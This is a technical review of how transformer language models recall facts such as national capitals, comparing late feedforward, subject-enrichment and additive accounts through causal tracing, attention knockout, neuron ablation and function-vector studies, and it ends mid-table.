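A more recent circuit search, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), only partly supports the circuit in GPT-2 Small. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ranked components by the gradients they receive across several paraphrases of a prompt. They tested the reverse task, in which the model completes "Ashgabat, the capital of" with "Turkmenistan". They singled out head L8H11, which Lv and colleagues had found moving the country when the prompt contained a solved example.

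Keeping the component of the stream associated with L8H11 increased the correct answer's lead by 0.40 logits on this task and by 0.42 on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Because this head helps in both directions of the capital relation and also with pronouns, it is more likely to carry information about the subject than to map countries to capitals.

*MicroLens* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, on two-step questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The argument, Texas, is not in the prompt, so the model must infer it from the city. At the final position, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of 25 American examples. The state appeared at a median layer of 23 and the capital at 27, out of 34 layers. In most errors, the model answered with the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa, which is what one would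 expect if the argument arrived but the function failed.

The pattern did not extend to cities elsewhere. In 77% of 51 prompts that went from a city to its country and then to the capital, the capital appeared no later than the country. *MicroLens* suggests that the model may have memorised a direct link from the city to the capital.

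## A second route: enriching the subject first and extracting the attribute later

In the account so far, attention carries "Poland" to the final position, and a late feedforward layer helps turn it into "Warsaw". The model could instead find the capital while it processes the word "Poland", and attention could then carry "Warsaw" forward. Geva and colleagues proposed this enrichment route in a 2023 paper, building on earlier experiments that suggested feedforward layers at the subject's position were involved.

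### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. It damages the information about the subject and then looks for internal vectors that bring the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal vectors.
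2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a saved vector at one position and layer. The resulting gain in the probability of "Seattle" measures that vector's effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. Restoring the feedforward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position.

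The middle feedforward layers compute something from the subject that the rest of the network needs, rather than just passing on information that was already there. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring the residual stream at a low layer while holding the later feedforward outputs at the same token in their corrupted state. The restoration then lost its effect. Holding attention outputs in their corrupted state instead caused no similar loss.

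Causal tracing cannot show what these feedforward layers compute. They might add "Seattle", or they might only identify "Space Needle" as a particular landmark, and the noise would disrupt either process. Meng and colleagues favoured the first explanation and changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such layer. But as Geva and colleagues point out, later work showed that edits elsewhere in the network can also change a fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

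### What the early layers add to the subject

Geva and colleagues examined the subject's vector using prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words.

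This share, the attributes rate, climbs to almost 50% in the upper-middle layers, far above the rate at other positions. The rate is only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings, so the layers must add most of these associations.

Geva and colleagues use the term subject enrichment for the process by which layers add information about the subject to the representation at its last token. To find out which layers do this in GPT-2 XL, they set the outputs of ten consecutive feedforward or attention layers to zero at that token. They then measured the attributes rate at layer 40, which is the share of the top tokens decoded from the representation that are related to the subject. Zeroing early feedforward layers lowered the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

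The measurement uses a loose definition of "attribute" that includes any uncommon word from the passages, which gives over 1,000 attributes per subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For the English footballer Mark Walters, one of the strongest feedforward neurons promotes "midfielder" along with "touchdowns" and "playoffs". Much of the measured enrichment therefore reflects the subject's general topic.

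Ravfogel and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to individual facts. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the vector at the subject's last token to the unembedding row of the answer, then tested it on new subjects. In five Qwen, Llama and Phi models, the map usually worked best on vectors from layers 50% to 80% of the way through the model.

They repeated the test in three of these models on an independent set of facts the models could recall. The map ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. The map may sometimes rely on clues such as a Polish-sounding name. Still, the result suggests that many subject vectors contain the requested attribute in a form that an attention head could extract, since attention heads also apply a linear map.

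### How the relation and subject reach the final position

Geva and colleagues traced the next steps with attention knockout, which stops the final position from attending to chosen tokens across several neighbouring layers. They blocked this attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking all the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

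Most of the subject information comes from the subject's last token. GPT-2 XL's prediction usually remained when that was the only subject token the final position could attend to. If the only one available was an earlier subject token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

These percentages partly reflect a side effect of blocking the first token. GPT models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, so blocking it harms predictions in ways that have little to do with the fact. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 caused a drop of less than 5% instead of about 20%. The peaks for subject and relation remained, so the evidence is stronger for their order than for the size of either effect.

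### Extracting the attribute

To see what attention brings from the subject, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention output at the final position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. They call a match an extraction event. They ran the same check on feedforward outputs.

| Answer is the output's top token in at least one layer | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
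|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Feedforward | 31.3% | 41% |

Many of these extractions depended on the enriched subject. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's attention layers subject vectors from earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Attention still produced the answer for about 30% of queries when the final position could not attend to the subject's tokens, so some extractions may not depend on reading the subject directly. Other tokens may have picked up information about the subject earlier, or the relation may have made the answer easy to guess.

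The heads do more than copy the subject's top tokens. Just before extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5, whereas extraction is defined as the answer ranking first in the attention output. A few answers ranked very far down the list could inflate that average. But if the average is typical, the requested attribute is usually not among the top 50 tokens that Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment.

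The comparison between attention and feedforward layers is also biased against relation vectors, because the extraction rates count only outputs whose top token is the answer. A feedforward output that raises all capitals equally would have "Warsaw" as its top token only by chance, even if the model could not answer without it. The layer that switches GPT-2 Small from country to capital, for example, matters even though its output does not have the answer as its top token.

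### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Some facts may be stored in the attention heads themselves. Geva and colleagues found the mapping from subject to answer in a head's weights for 30% to 40% of extraction events. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple".

The test uses plain token embeddings, without enrichment, so the attention head may be looking up these facts itself. For the other facts, it may need the information that the feedforward layers have added to the subject.

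Some of the mappings are closer to guesses than to stored facts. One frequently used head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and another maps "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam". Either mapping could help the model produce a person's correct nationality even if the model stores no facts about that person.

### The Poland prompt by both routes

For "The capital of Poland is", the two accounts differ as follows:

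| | Late feedforward route | Enrichment route |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model looks up the capital | A late feedforward layer | Early feedforward layers, a head's weights, or both |
| Position | "is" | "Poland", or on the way from "Poland" to "is" |
| What attention carries | "Poland" | "Warsaw" |
| Top token at "is" before the answer | "Poland" | Not necessarily "Poland" |

If the late layer adds the same vector for every country, the left column cannot be a complete explanation. By the selection condition, the preference for Warsaw over Beijing must then come from somewhere else, and the enrichment route can supply it.

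Suppose attention outputs a vector that scores "Poland" 5, "Warsaw" 3 and "Beijing" 1, and a late feedforward layer then adds 4 to every capital. The totals are 5, 7 and 5. The logit lens would show "Poland" on top before that layer and "Warsaw" after it, as Merullo and colleagues found. But the information that favors Warsaw over Beijing was already in the attention output. The extraction test would miss it because the top token of that output is "Poland". In GPT-2 XL, the answer was never the top token of an attention output for 31.8% of queries, and some of those could be cases like this.

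So attention can carry both the subject and the attribute, and their relative strength determines which pattern a researcher sees. This fits GPT-2 Small, where head L9H8 carries the country along with some information about its capital.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical argument without new experiments, describes both routes as "feature recall". When a feature is active in the input, the layer adds a vector stored in its weights, in proportion to the feature's activity. For example, a "Michael Jordan" feature might trigger a "basketball player" vector.

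In subject enrichment, each subject triggers different vectors, whereas with a relation vector, "capital of" would trigger the same vector for every country. Beckmann notes that one can also describe the same matrix multiplication as combining input features rather than recalling stored ones. To distinguish recall from combination, the paper proposes measuring how much a single input feature dominates the weights leading to each output feature. Applying this measure to a late feedforward layer could show whether the relation alone triggers the shift toward capitals.

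### When would a model copy the bare subject?

Merullo and colleagues write that it is unclear how and when the two mechanisms interact, but they speculate that a model may use the late feedforward route when it cannot enrich the subject. The attention heads that would have fetched the attribute would then copy the plain subject instead, and a later layer would have to transform it.

The suggestion fits their capitalisation task fairly well, since a model has little reason to add "Brown" to every occurrence of "brown". It fits capitals less well, because Poland is a familiar country and the separate circuit analysis of GPT-2 Medium found that feedforward layers built up the representation at the country's position and attention heads promoted the capital directly. Enrichment was therefore apparently available for capitals, the relation that gave the clearest evidence of late function application.

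Three experiments could test the idea:

- **Prevent enrichment.** Cancel the early feedforward outputs at "Poland" and track both words at the final position. "Poland" should become more prominent there, and the late feedforward layers should do more of the work. Geva and colleagues cancelled these outputs but measured only the effect on the subject's own vector.
- **Compare subjects.** Measure how readable the capital is at each country's position. Countries with the least readable capitals should show the strongest argument formation.
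- **Swap the relation.** Save what the heads bring from "Poland" in a prompt about its official language, and insert it into the prompt about its capital. If the heads carry only the bare subject, the answer should stay "Warsaw". If they carry the requested attribute, it should shift toward "Polish".

Evidence on the last point is indirect. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expressed, using attention head outputs just before the answer in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time with the full outputs and about 65% of the time with only the part that came from the subject's last token, compared with 20% by chance.

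This supports the claim that much of the information about the relation is carried separately from the subject. The 65% might also mean that heads retrieve something suited to the relation, as the enrichment route requires. But the type of subject already gives a clue to the relation, since a text about a river is unlikely to be about someone's mother.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) shows heads in Gemma 2 2B promoting attributes more directly. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found that heads of this kind also often fetch attributes the prompt does not ask for, so the answer in the swapping experiment might stay "Warsaw" even if the heads carried attributes.

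### Does the division hold in newer models?

Researchers have tested the early part of the enrichment route in many newer models, and Qwen models are the main apparent exception. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated causal tracing and related tests on 17 models and argued that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention layers. In these models, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer's probability.

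The paper's severing test suggests the opposite. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most important attention layers in their corrupted state reduced the effect of restoration by only 8%, compared with 84% for feedforward layers. The paper attributes the small reduction to alternative paths through attention, and treats the damage from blocking early attention outright as stronger evidence. Blocking early attention also did clear damage in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference does not strictly follow model families.

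*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already reported an early attention effect in GPT-J. It suggested that the effect probably came from recognising names that span several tokens and played little role in recalling facts about the subject. This cannot fully explain the Qwen results, because the effect persisted there with single-token subjects.

The best evidence that the basic pattern carries over comes from Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). They found the main effect in early-to-middle feedforward layers at the subject's last token in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen.

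Park and Jo found the same site in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Geva and colleagues had suggested that information gathers at the last subject token because earlier tokens cannot attend to the whole name. Every token in a diffusion model can, so the result is surprising. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

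The order in which information arrives is less consistent across models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba models, which pass information between positions through a recurrent state instead of attention. Blocking the flow from the subject to the final position did the most damage in fairly late layers, as in GPT-2. But the Mamba models depended on the relation's tokens in late layers, while GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral depended on them in early layers.

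When Endy and colleagues stopped Mamba-1's final position from reading itself in the last nine layers, the answer's probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They could not explain this. The result is a reason for caution about the method, because the knockout may push the model into states it never normally reaches.

Hybrid models have both an attention memory and a recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a small dictionary or list, then kept only one of the two memories. The models retained 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at retrieving an item with only the attention memory, and retrieved nothing with only the recurrent state. Attention may therefore also do the retrieval when these models recall facts, but the test cannot show where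 they look up facts stored in their weights, because its items were in the prompt.

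## Several partial contributions that add up to the answer

A late feedforward layer can raise the scores of all capitals while attention heads add information that favours Warsaw, so neither has to produce the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues found that recall works roughly this way in the language model Pythia-2.8b. They measured what each component adds at the final position, including the wrong answers it promotes.

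### Two sets of candidates

Two sets of attributes are defined for each prompt. S contains the subject's attributes, including those the prompt doesn't ask about. R contains the possible answers to the relation for any subject. When the prompt asks for Germany's capital, S includes "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", R includes "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", and both include the right answer, "Berlin".

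Tracking whole sets of answers reveals effects that comparing two answers would miss. Earlier research on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" compared only the scores of "Mary" and "John". Chughtai and colleagues point out that this comparison can explain why a model picks the right name, but not why it produces a name at all.

### Splitting a head by what it reads

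A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so direct logit attribution can credit each of those tokens separately. The token at position j contributes

αⱼ (u · Mxⱼ) / n

to the answer's logit, where αⱼ is the attention weight on that token, xⱼ is its normalised vector, M is the head's linear map, u is the answer's unembedding row and n is the final divisor. Adding these terms over the subject's tokens gives the head's subject part, and adding them over the relation's words gives its relation part.

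Chughtai and colleagues average each head's subject part and relation part over all prompts about one relation. They call the head a subject head if the subject part is more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed.

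### One prompt, part by part

On the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the components promote quite different tokens:

| Component | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| Subject head L16H12 | France, Paris |
| Subject head L17H2 | Paris, France, London |
| Strongest relation head | territory, territories, countries ("France" is eleventh) |
| Mixed head L23H22, subject part | French, France, Paris |
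| Mixed head L23H22, relation part | France, Paris, French |
| All feedforward layers combined | Niger, Burk (as in Burkina Faso), Georgia ("France" is not in the top 50) |
| Whole model | France, Belgium, Paris |

The model's second and third choices reflect the two sets: Belgium is a country, and Paris is a fact about the tower.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't answer the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still significantly promotes "basketball". L21H9 promotes "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. L17H17, which usually promotes countries, promotes "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because of his surname. A few heads do behave differently depending on the question. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject when the requested fact is a country or city.

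Relation heads promote many members of R, along with words for the category itself. For England's capital, the strongest relation head ranks "city" and "cities" above "London", "Paris" and "Delhi". When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, average performance did not fall. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the mixed head L23H22 adds 1.18 to the logit of "France" from the subject and 0.42 from the relation.

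### How constant the feedforward boost is

Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct contributions of all feedforward layers at the final position and compared the totals across subjects. The layers promoted some sports, countries and cities more than others, but this pattern varied little with the subject. They did not specifically promote the correct answer over other members of R.

This measures a class-wide boost more directly than the transplants in GPT-2 Medium, which tracked only the correct answer. But the class may be broader than "capitals". For England, the top tokens were Budapest, Oslo and Birmingham, with Cincinnati fifth. Warsaw was 32nd, and London was not in the top 50. The list also includes Manchester, Brighton and Leeds, which may appear because the subject is England. A list for another country would help test this.

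In a separate test of indirect effects, Chughtai and colleagues replaced every feedforward output at the final position with the output from a prompt about a different athlete. On average, this did not move the prediction toward the other athlete's sport. For some other relations, though, the feedforward outputs did have important effects that depended on the subject, which they do not explain.

### What makes a sum additive

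Since every transformer's logits are sums, Chughtai and colleagues give "additive" a stricter meaning. A model computes an answer additively if:

1. Several components each directly raise the correct answer's logit relative to the average token.
2. Their effects on the rest of the vocabulary are meaningfully different.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if no single component ranks it first.

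Their example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The model also adds a constant of −1.5, so the score is positive only if the number is divisible by both.

| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
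| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Only 6 gets a positive total. A model that memorised the multiples of 6 would give the same answers without adding partial contributions. Two identical components would fail the second condition because they would only make the model more confident.

The margin in this example is small. If "no" has a score of zero, a total of 0.5 gives "yes" a probability of only 62%. Multiplying every contribution by ten would raise it to over 99%. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models can promote many wrong answers a little and still answer correctly, as long as the right answer has a large lead once all contributions are added.

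### How the sum selects Warsaw

Suppose subject information and a constant boost to cities add the following scores:

| Token | Subject information | Boost to cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Kraków | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Poland | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Polish | 2 | 0 | 2 |

"Warsaw" has the highest total, although it does not have the sole highest score in either column. The selection condition implies that its lead over "Kraków" and "Beijing" must come from the subject information.

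In the transplants, the inserted vector could have supplied the boost, while the country already at the final position supplied the subject information. If the boost was as uneven as in Pythia, it could also have caused errors such as answering Vienna for Armenia. For example, if the subject information favours Yerevan over Vienna by 0.5 but the boost favours Vienna over Yerevan by 1, Vienna scores 0.5 higher overall.

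If subject heads bring in facts that the prompt didn't ask for, changing the relation late in the network should still be able to change the answer. Agarwal found that adding a constant relation vector in late layers switched the answer to the new relation in 41% to 76% of cases. For a question about France's capital, "French" may already have been available when the vector was added, or the remaining layers could have retrieved it afterwards.

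### How much each part matters

In Pythia-2.8b, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feedforward layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the logit.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each part's direct contribution and measured how much the loss changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. For capitals, the average loss was 1.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of 24%. The last column lists the typical probabilities for the other losses.

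| Direct contribution removed | Increase in loss | Typical probability of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% |
| Subject heads | 67% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 91% | 7% |
| Relation heads | 206% | 1.3% |
| Feedforward layers | 223% | 1.1% |

Removing a boost to all cities does the most damage here, probably because the right capital then has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. The pattern varies between relations. For the league an athlete plays in, removing subject heads raised the loss by 170%, while removing feedforward layers raised it by 105%.

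### Limits of the evidence

The dataset has only 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, and the task about capitals includes just ten countries. Chughtai and colleagues chose facts with clear categories and mostly common answers. They report that the additive pattern also holds for less common words but is often harder to see in individual components.

The shares above may understate the role of relation heads because direct logit attribution leaves out effects through later layers. A head might matter mainly because its output causes a later feedforward layer to promote cities. Chughtai and colleagues consider this kind of interaction likely but did not trace it.

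The researchers found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but the types were less distinct in the largest Pythia model they describe. In that model, head L26H6 attended only to the relation's words, yet promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently reached the head through words such as "sport".

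A similar test on mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b gave weaker evidence. Blocking this path worsened the correct answer's rank in the heads' relation parts by 167 places on average. But one of the 18 cases accounted for nearly all of that, and the median change was two places.

This kind of mixing requires the subject to come first, as it does in these prompts. In "The capital of Poland is", "capital" comes before "Poland", so the vector at "Poland" can reflect the request for a capital, and subject heads might bring in fewer irrelevant facts.

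It is also unclear how far the shares apply to other architectures. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that the number of attention heads does not explain why Llama and Qwen models seem to differ in where they recall facts. The type of attention does not explain it either, because both families use the same type.

Evidence from a different method also suggests that some heads serve a whole relation and others only particular facts. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced which components contributed to 160 facts as OLMo-7B trained. The number of heads specific to a relation's answers rose from 8 to 78, and the number specific to individual answers rose from 11 to 99. Only about 20% of the heads that were specific to individual answers in either the last intermediate snapshot or the final model were so in both. This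 instability is less surprising because that snapshot came less than a third of the way through training.

### A causal test of additivity

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested whether separate contributions add up when their indirect effects are included. They used prompts whose correct completion depends on the year. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid", and the same sentence about 2020 with "Juventus". Both teams belong to S and to R, so boosting football clubs does not favor one over the other.

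The year could influence the answer by changing the vector at "Ronaldo" or by reaching the final position directly. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from every later position, then allowed it again for the subject, the final position or both. They measured how much each route increased the right team's lead over a team from another year.

In Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open. In a DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% lower than the gain with both open. This is better evidence of additivity than direct logit attribution, whose terms add up by construction. Here, later layers could have made the routes interact, but apparently did so very little. The experiment covered only one English template, with the year always first.

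The same experiments suggest that feedforward layers do more than promote a class. Niwa and colleagues took what the final position reads from one year and added it to a run about another year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers' leads when the feedforward layers at the final position could respond, but at most about 1% with those layers' outputs held fixed. Direct logit attribution located the preference for the right team in the upper feedforward layers.

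So late feedforward layers can favour one member of R over another, which a constant vector cannot do. They may add both a class-wide boost and a part that depends on the year. Chughtai and colleagues might have missed the second part because their questions had only one correct answer, or because they studied a smaller model.

### Neurons specific to a relation

If a feedforward layer writes a relation vector, some neurons should respond to the relation whatever the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). They covered 12 relations, including a company's chief executive and a star's constellation, but not national capitals.

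For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activity separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They selected the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the feedforward neurons in the 7B model, and set them to zero while the model answered questions about 50 new subjects. Accuracy fell for most relations. Removing 3,000 random neurons instead made little difference to accuracy on the facts used to find the original neurons.

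The number of neurons that mattered varied widely by relation. In the 7B model, removing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. Removing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%.

A test by Liu and colleagues fits the additive account particularly well. They found 103 answers that changed when they removed 3,000 neurons but not when they removed only 1,000 of those neurons. Removing only the other 2,000 changed just 25 of the 103. For example, if an answer leads by 3 logits and each of the two groups contributes 2, removing either group leaves it ahead, but removing both puts it behind.

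The neurons may not be as independent of particular facts as Liu and colleagues conclude. They write that the test facts share no entities with the facts used to find the neurons, but their design guarantees this only for subjects. Many stars share a constellation, so the same answers almost certainly appear in both sets. Some of the neurons may promote a common answer, which would also explain why so few matter for constellations. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

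Neurons could also respond to the wording of the templates, but wording is unlikely to explain everything, because removing neurons found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too.

Many neurons also serve several relations. The sets for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in the 7B model, perhaps because the two relations have many of the same subjects. Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another, as one would expect if those neurons had been promoting the wrong class of answers.

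These neurons would produce a relation vector only if their activations at the final position were nearly the same for every subject. Liu and colleagues averaged activity over the whole prompt and did not test this. They also counted the coordinates of a layer's output as neurons, so some of their "neurons" are not columns of W₂ with their own activations.

### Which contributions identify the relation

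*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* used the same ranking method to choose inputs for linear classifiers, which learned to distinguish five relations using five examples of each. It tested both attention outputs and feedforward signals in the same four models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each head's output, kept separate | 90–91% |
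| Each head's effect on feedforward activations | 88–91% |
| Combined attention state | 75–87% |
| Combined feedforward activations | 80–86% |
| Each head's output from the subject's last token | 65% |
| The effect of that part on feedforward activations | 72–74% |

Keeping the heads separate matters more than whether the signal comes from attention or feedforward layers. This fits the idea that different heads carry different parts of the answer. The best signal also depends on the amount of training data. With ten relations, the feedforward version did slightly better than the attention version in all four models. With only one example per relation, separate heads did much worse than the combined attention state.

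The method calculates the feedforward layers' response using gates fixed by the full input, including the relation's words. Those gates could add relation information to a signal that supposedly comes only from the subject, so the increase from 65% to between 72% and 74% does not necessarily show that the layers extract extra relation information from the subject.

The feedforward measurements are also taken before W₂ is applied, so they do not show what the layer writes to the residual stream. A classifier can use information that the model ignores, and the paper notes that its attributions explain the classifier's decisions rather than the model's computation.

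In a harder test with 16 relations, results varied greatly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for a star's constellation but only 40% for "part of". The database behind the test lists 88 possible answers for the first relation and more than 570,000 for the second. Precision tended to be lower for relations with more possible answers. The signal also tended to be concentrated in fewer heads for the relations that were easiest to identify.

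## Relation vectors inferred from examples, and why training might produce them

Most of the prompts so far include words for the relation, such as "capital of". The list "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" has no such words, but a good model still continues it with "Beijing". Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

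The examples may fit more than one relation. Tokyo and Paris are their countries' largest cities as well as their capitals, so "Shanghai" would also be a defensible answer for China. Adding "Australia Canberra" would rule out that answer, because Canberra is Australia's capital but not its largest city.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a single vector can stand in for the examples. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with "Yellow". Their procedure has three steps:

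1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" without any examples.
3. At the same layer, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved vector contains nothing about "Corn", and the second prompt contains no examples, so the examples can affect the answer only through the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models with the vector reached about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector, they reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy.

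The replacement also deletes any information about "Corn" that the arrow's position held, so later attention heads have to copy the query there after the task is in place. In the feedforward transplants, by contrast, the country was already at the final position before the vector was added.

A task vector can override the examples in the prompt. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet but the inserted vector came from an uppercasing task, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for the capital-city task's vector included "capital" and "cities" as well as "Paris" and "Madrid".

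### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues traced this kind of information to a few attention heads. They built a function vector as follows:

1. For each head, average its output at the final position over many prompts with ten examples of the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a relation. Insert one head's average output, and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
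3. Repeat this for many tasks and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they kept ten of 448.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads.

They then added the sum to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

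| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The country-capital vector scored 83.2% in GPT-J without examples, which is above average. GPT-J can evidently recall many capitals, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason the feedforward vector of Merullo and colleagues had only a weak effect on capitals in this model.

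Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but adding the capital vector made it continue with Amsterdam.

Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by taking the vector for "capital of the first country", adding the one for "copy the last item" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from the task itself and 32% for prompts with ten examples. The same method largely failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for ordinary prompts.

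### How several examples combine

A function vector averaged over many prompts gives little information about how the model weighs the examples within a single prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this weighting, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They let the final position attend to only one example and the query, recorded the resulting function vector, and repeated this for every example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925.

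Some of this match is unsurprising, since an attention head's output is always a weighted sum over tokens. The more important finding is that one set of weights, depending only on an example's place in the list, worked across many prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted the weighted sum into prompts without examples, it also recovered most of the full vector's effect.

They then mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones that fitted two tasks at once, as "Japan Tokyo" does. The heads attended more to the clear examples, even when there were twice as many ambiguous ones. Part of this preference comes from the examples themselves, and the preference grew stronger when later examples could attend to earlier ones. "Australia Canberra" should therefore count for more than "Japan Tokyo" in the list of capitals.

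### How a function vector leads to an answer

Function vectors and feedforward vectors come from different parts of the network and work at different depths.

| | Task vector | Function vector | Feedforward vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Whole residual stream | Selected attention heads | One feedforward layer |
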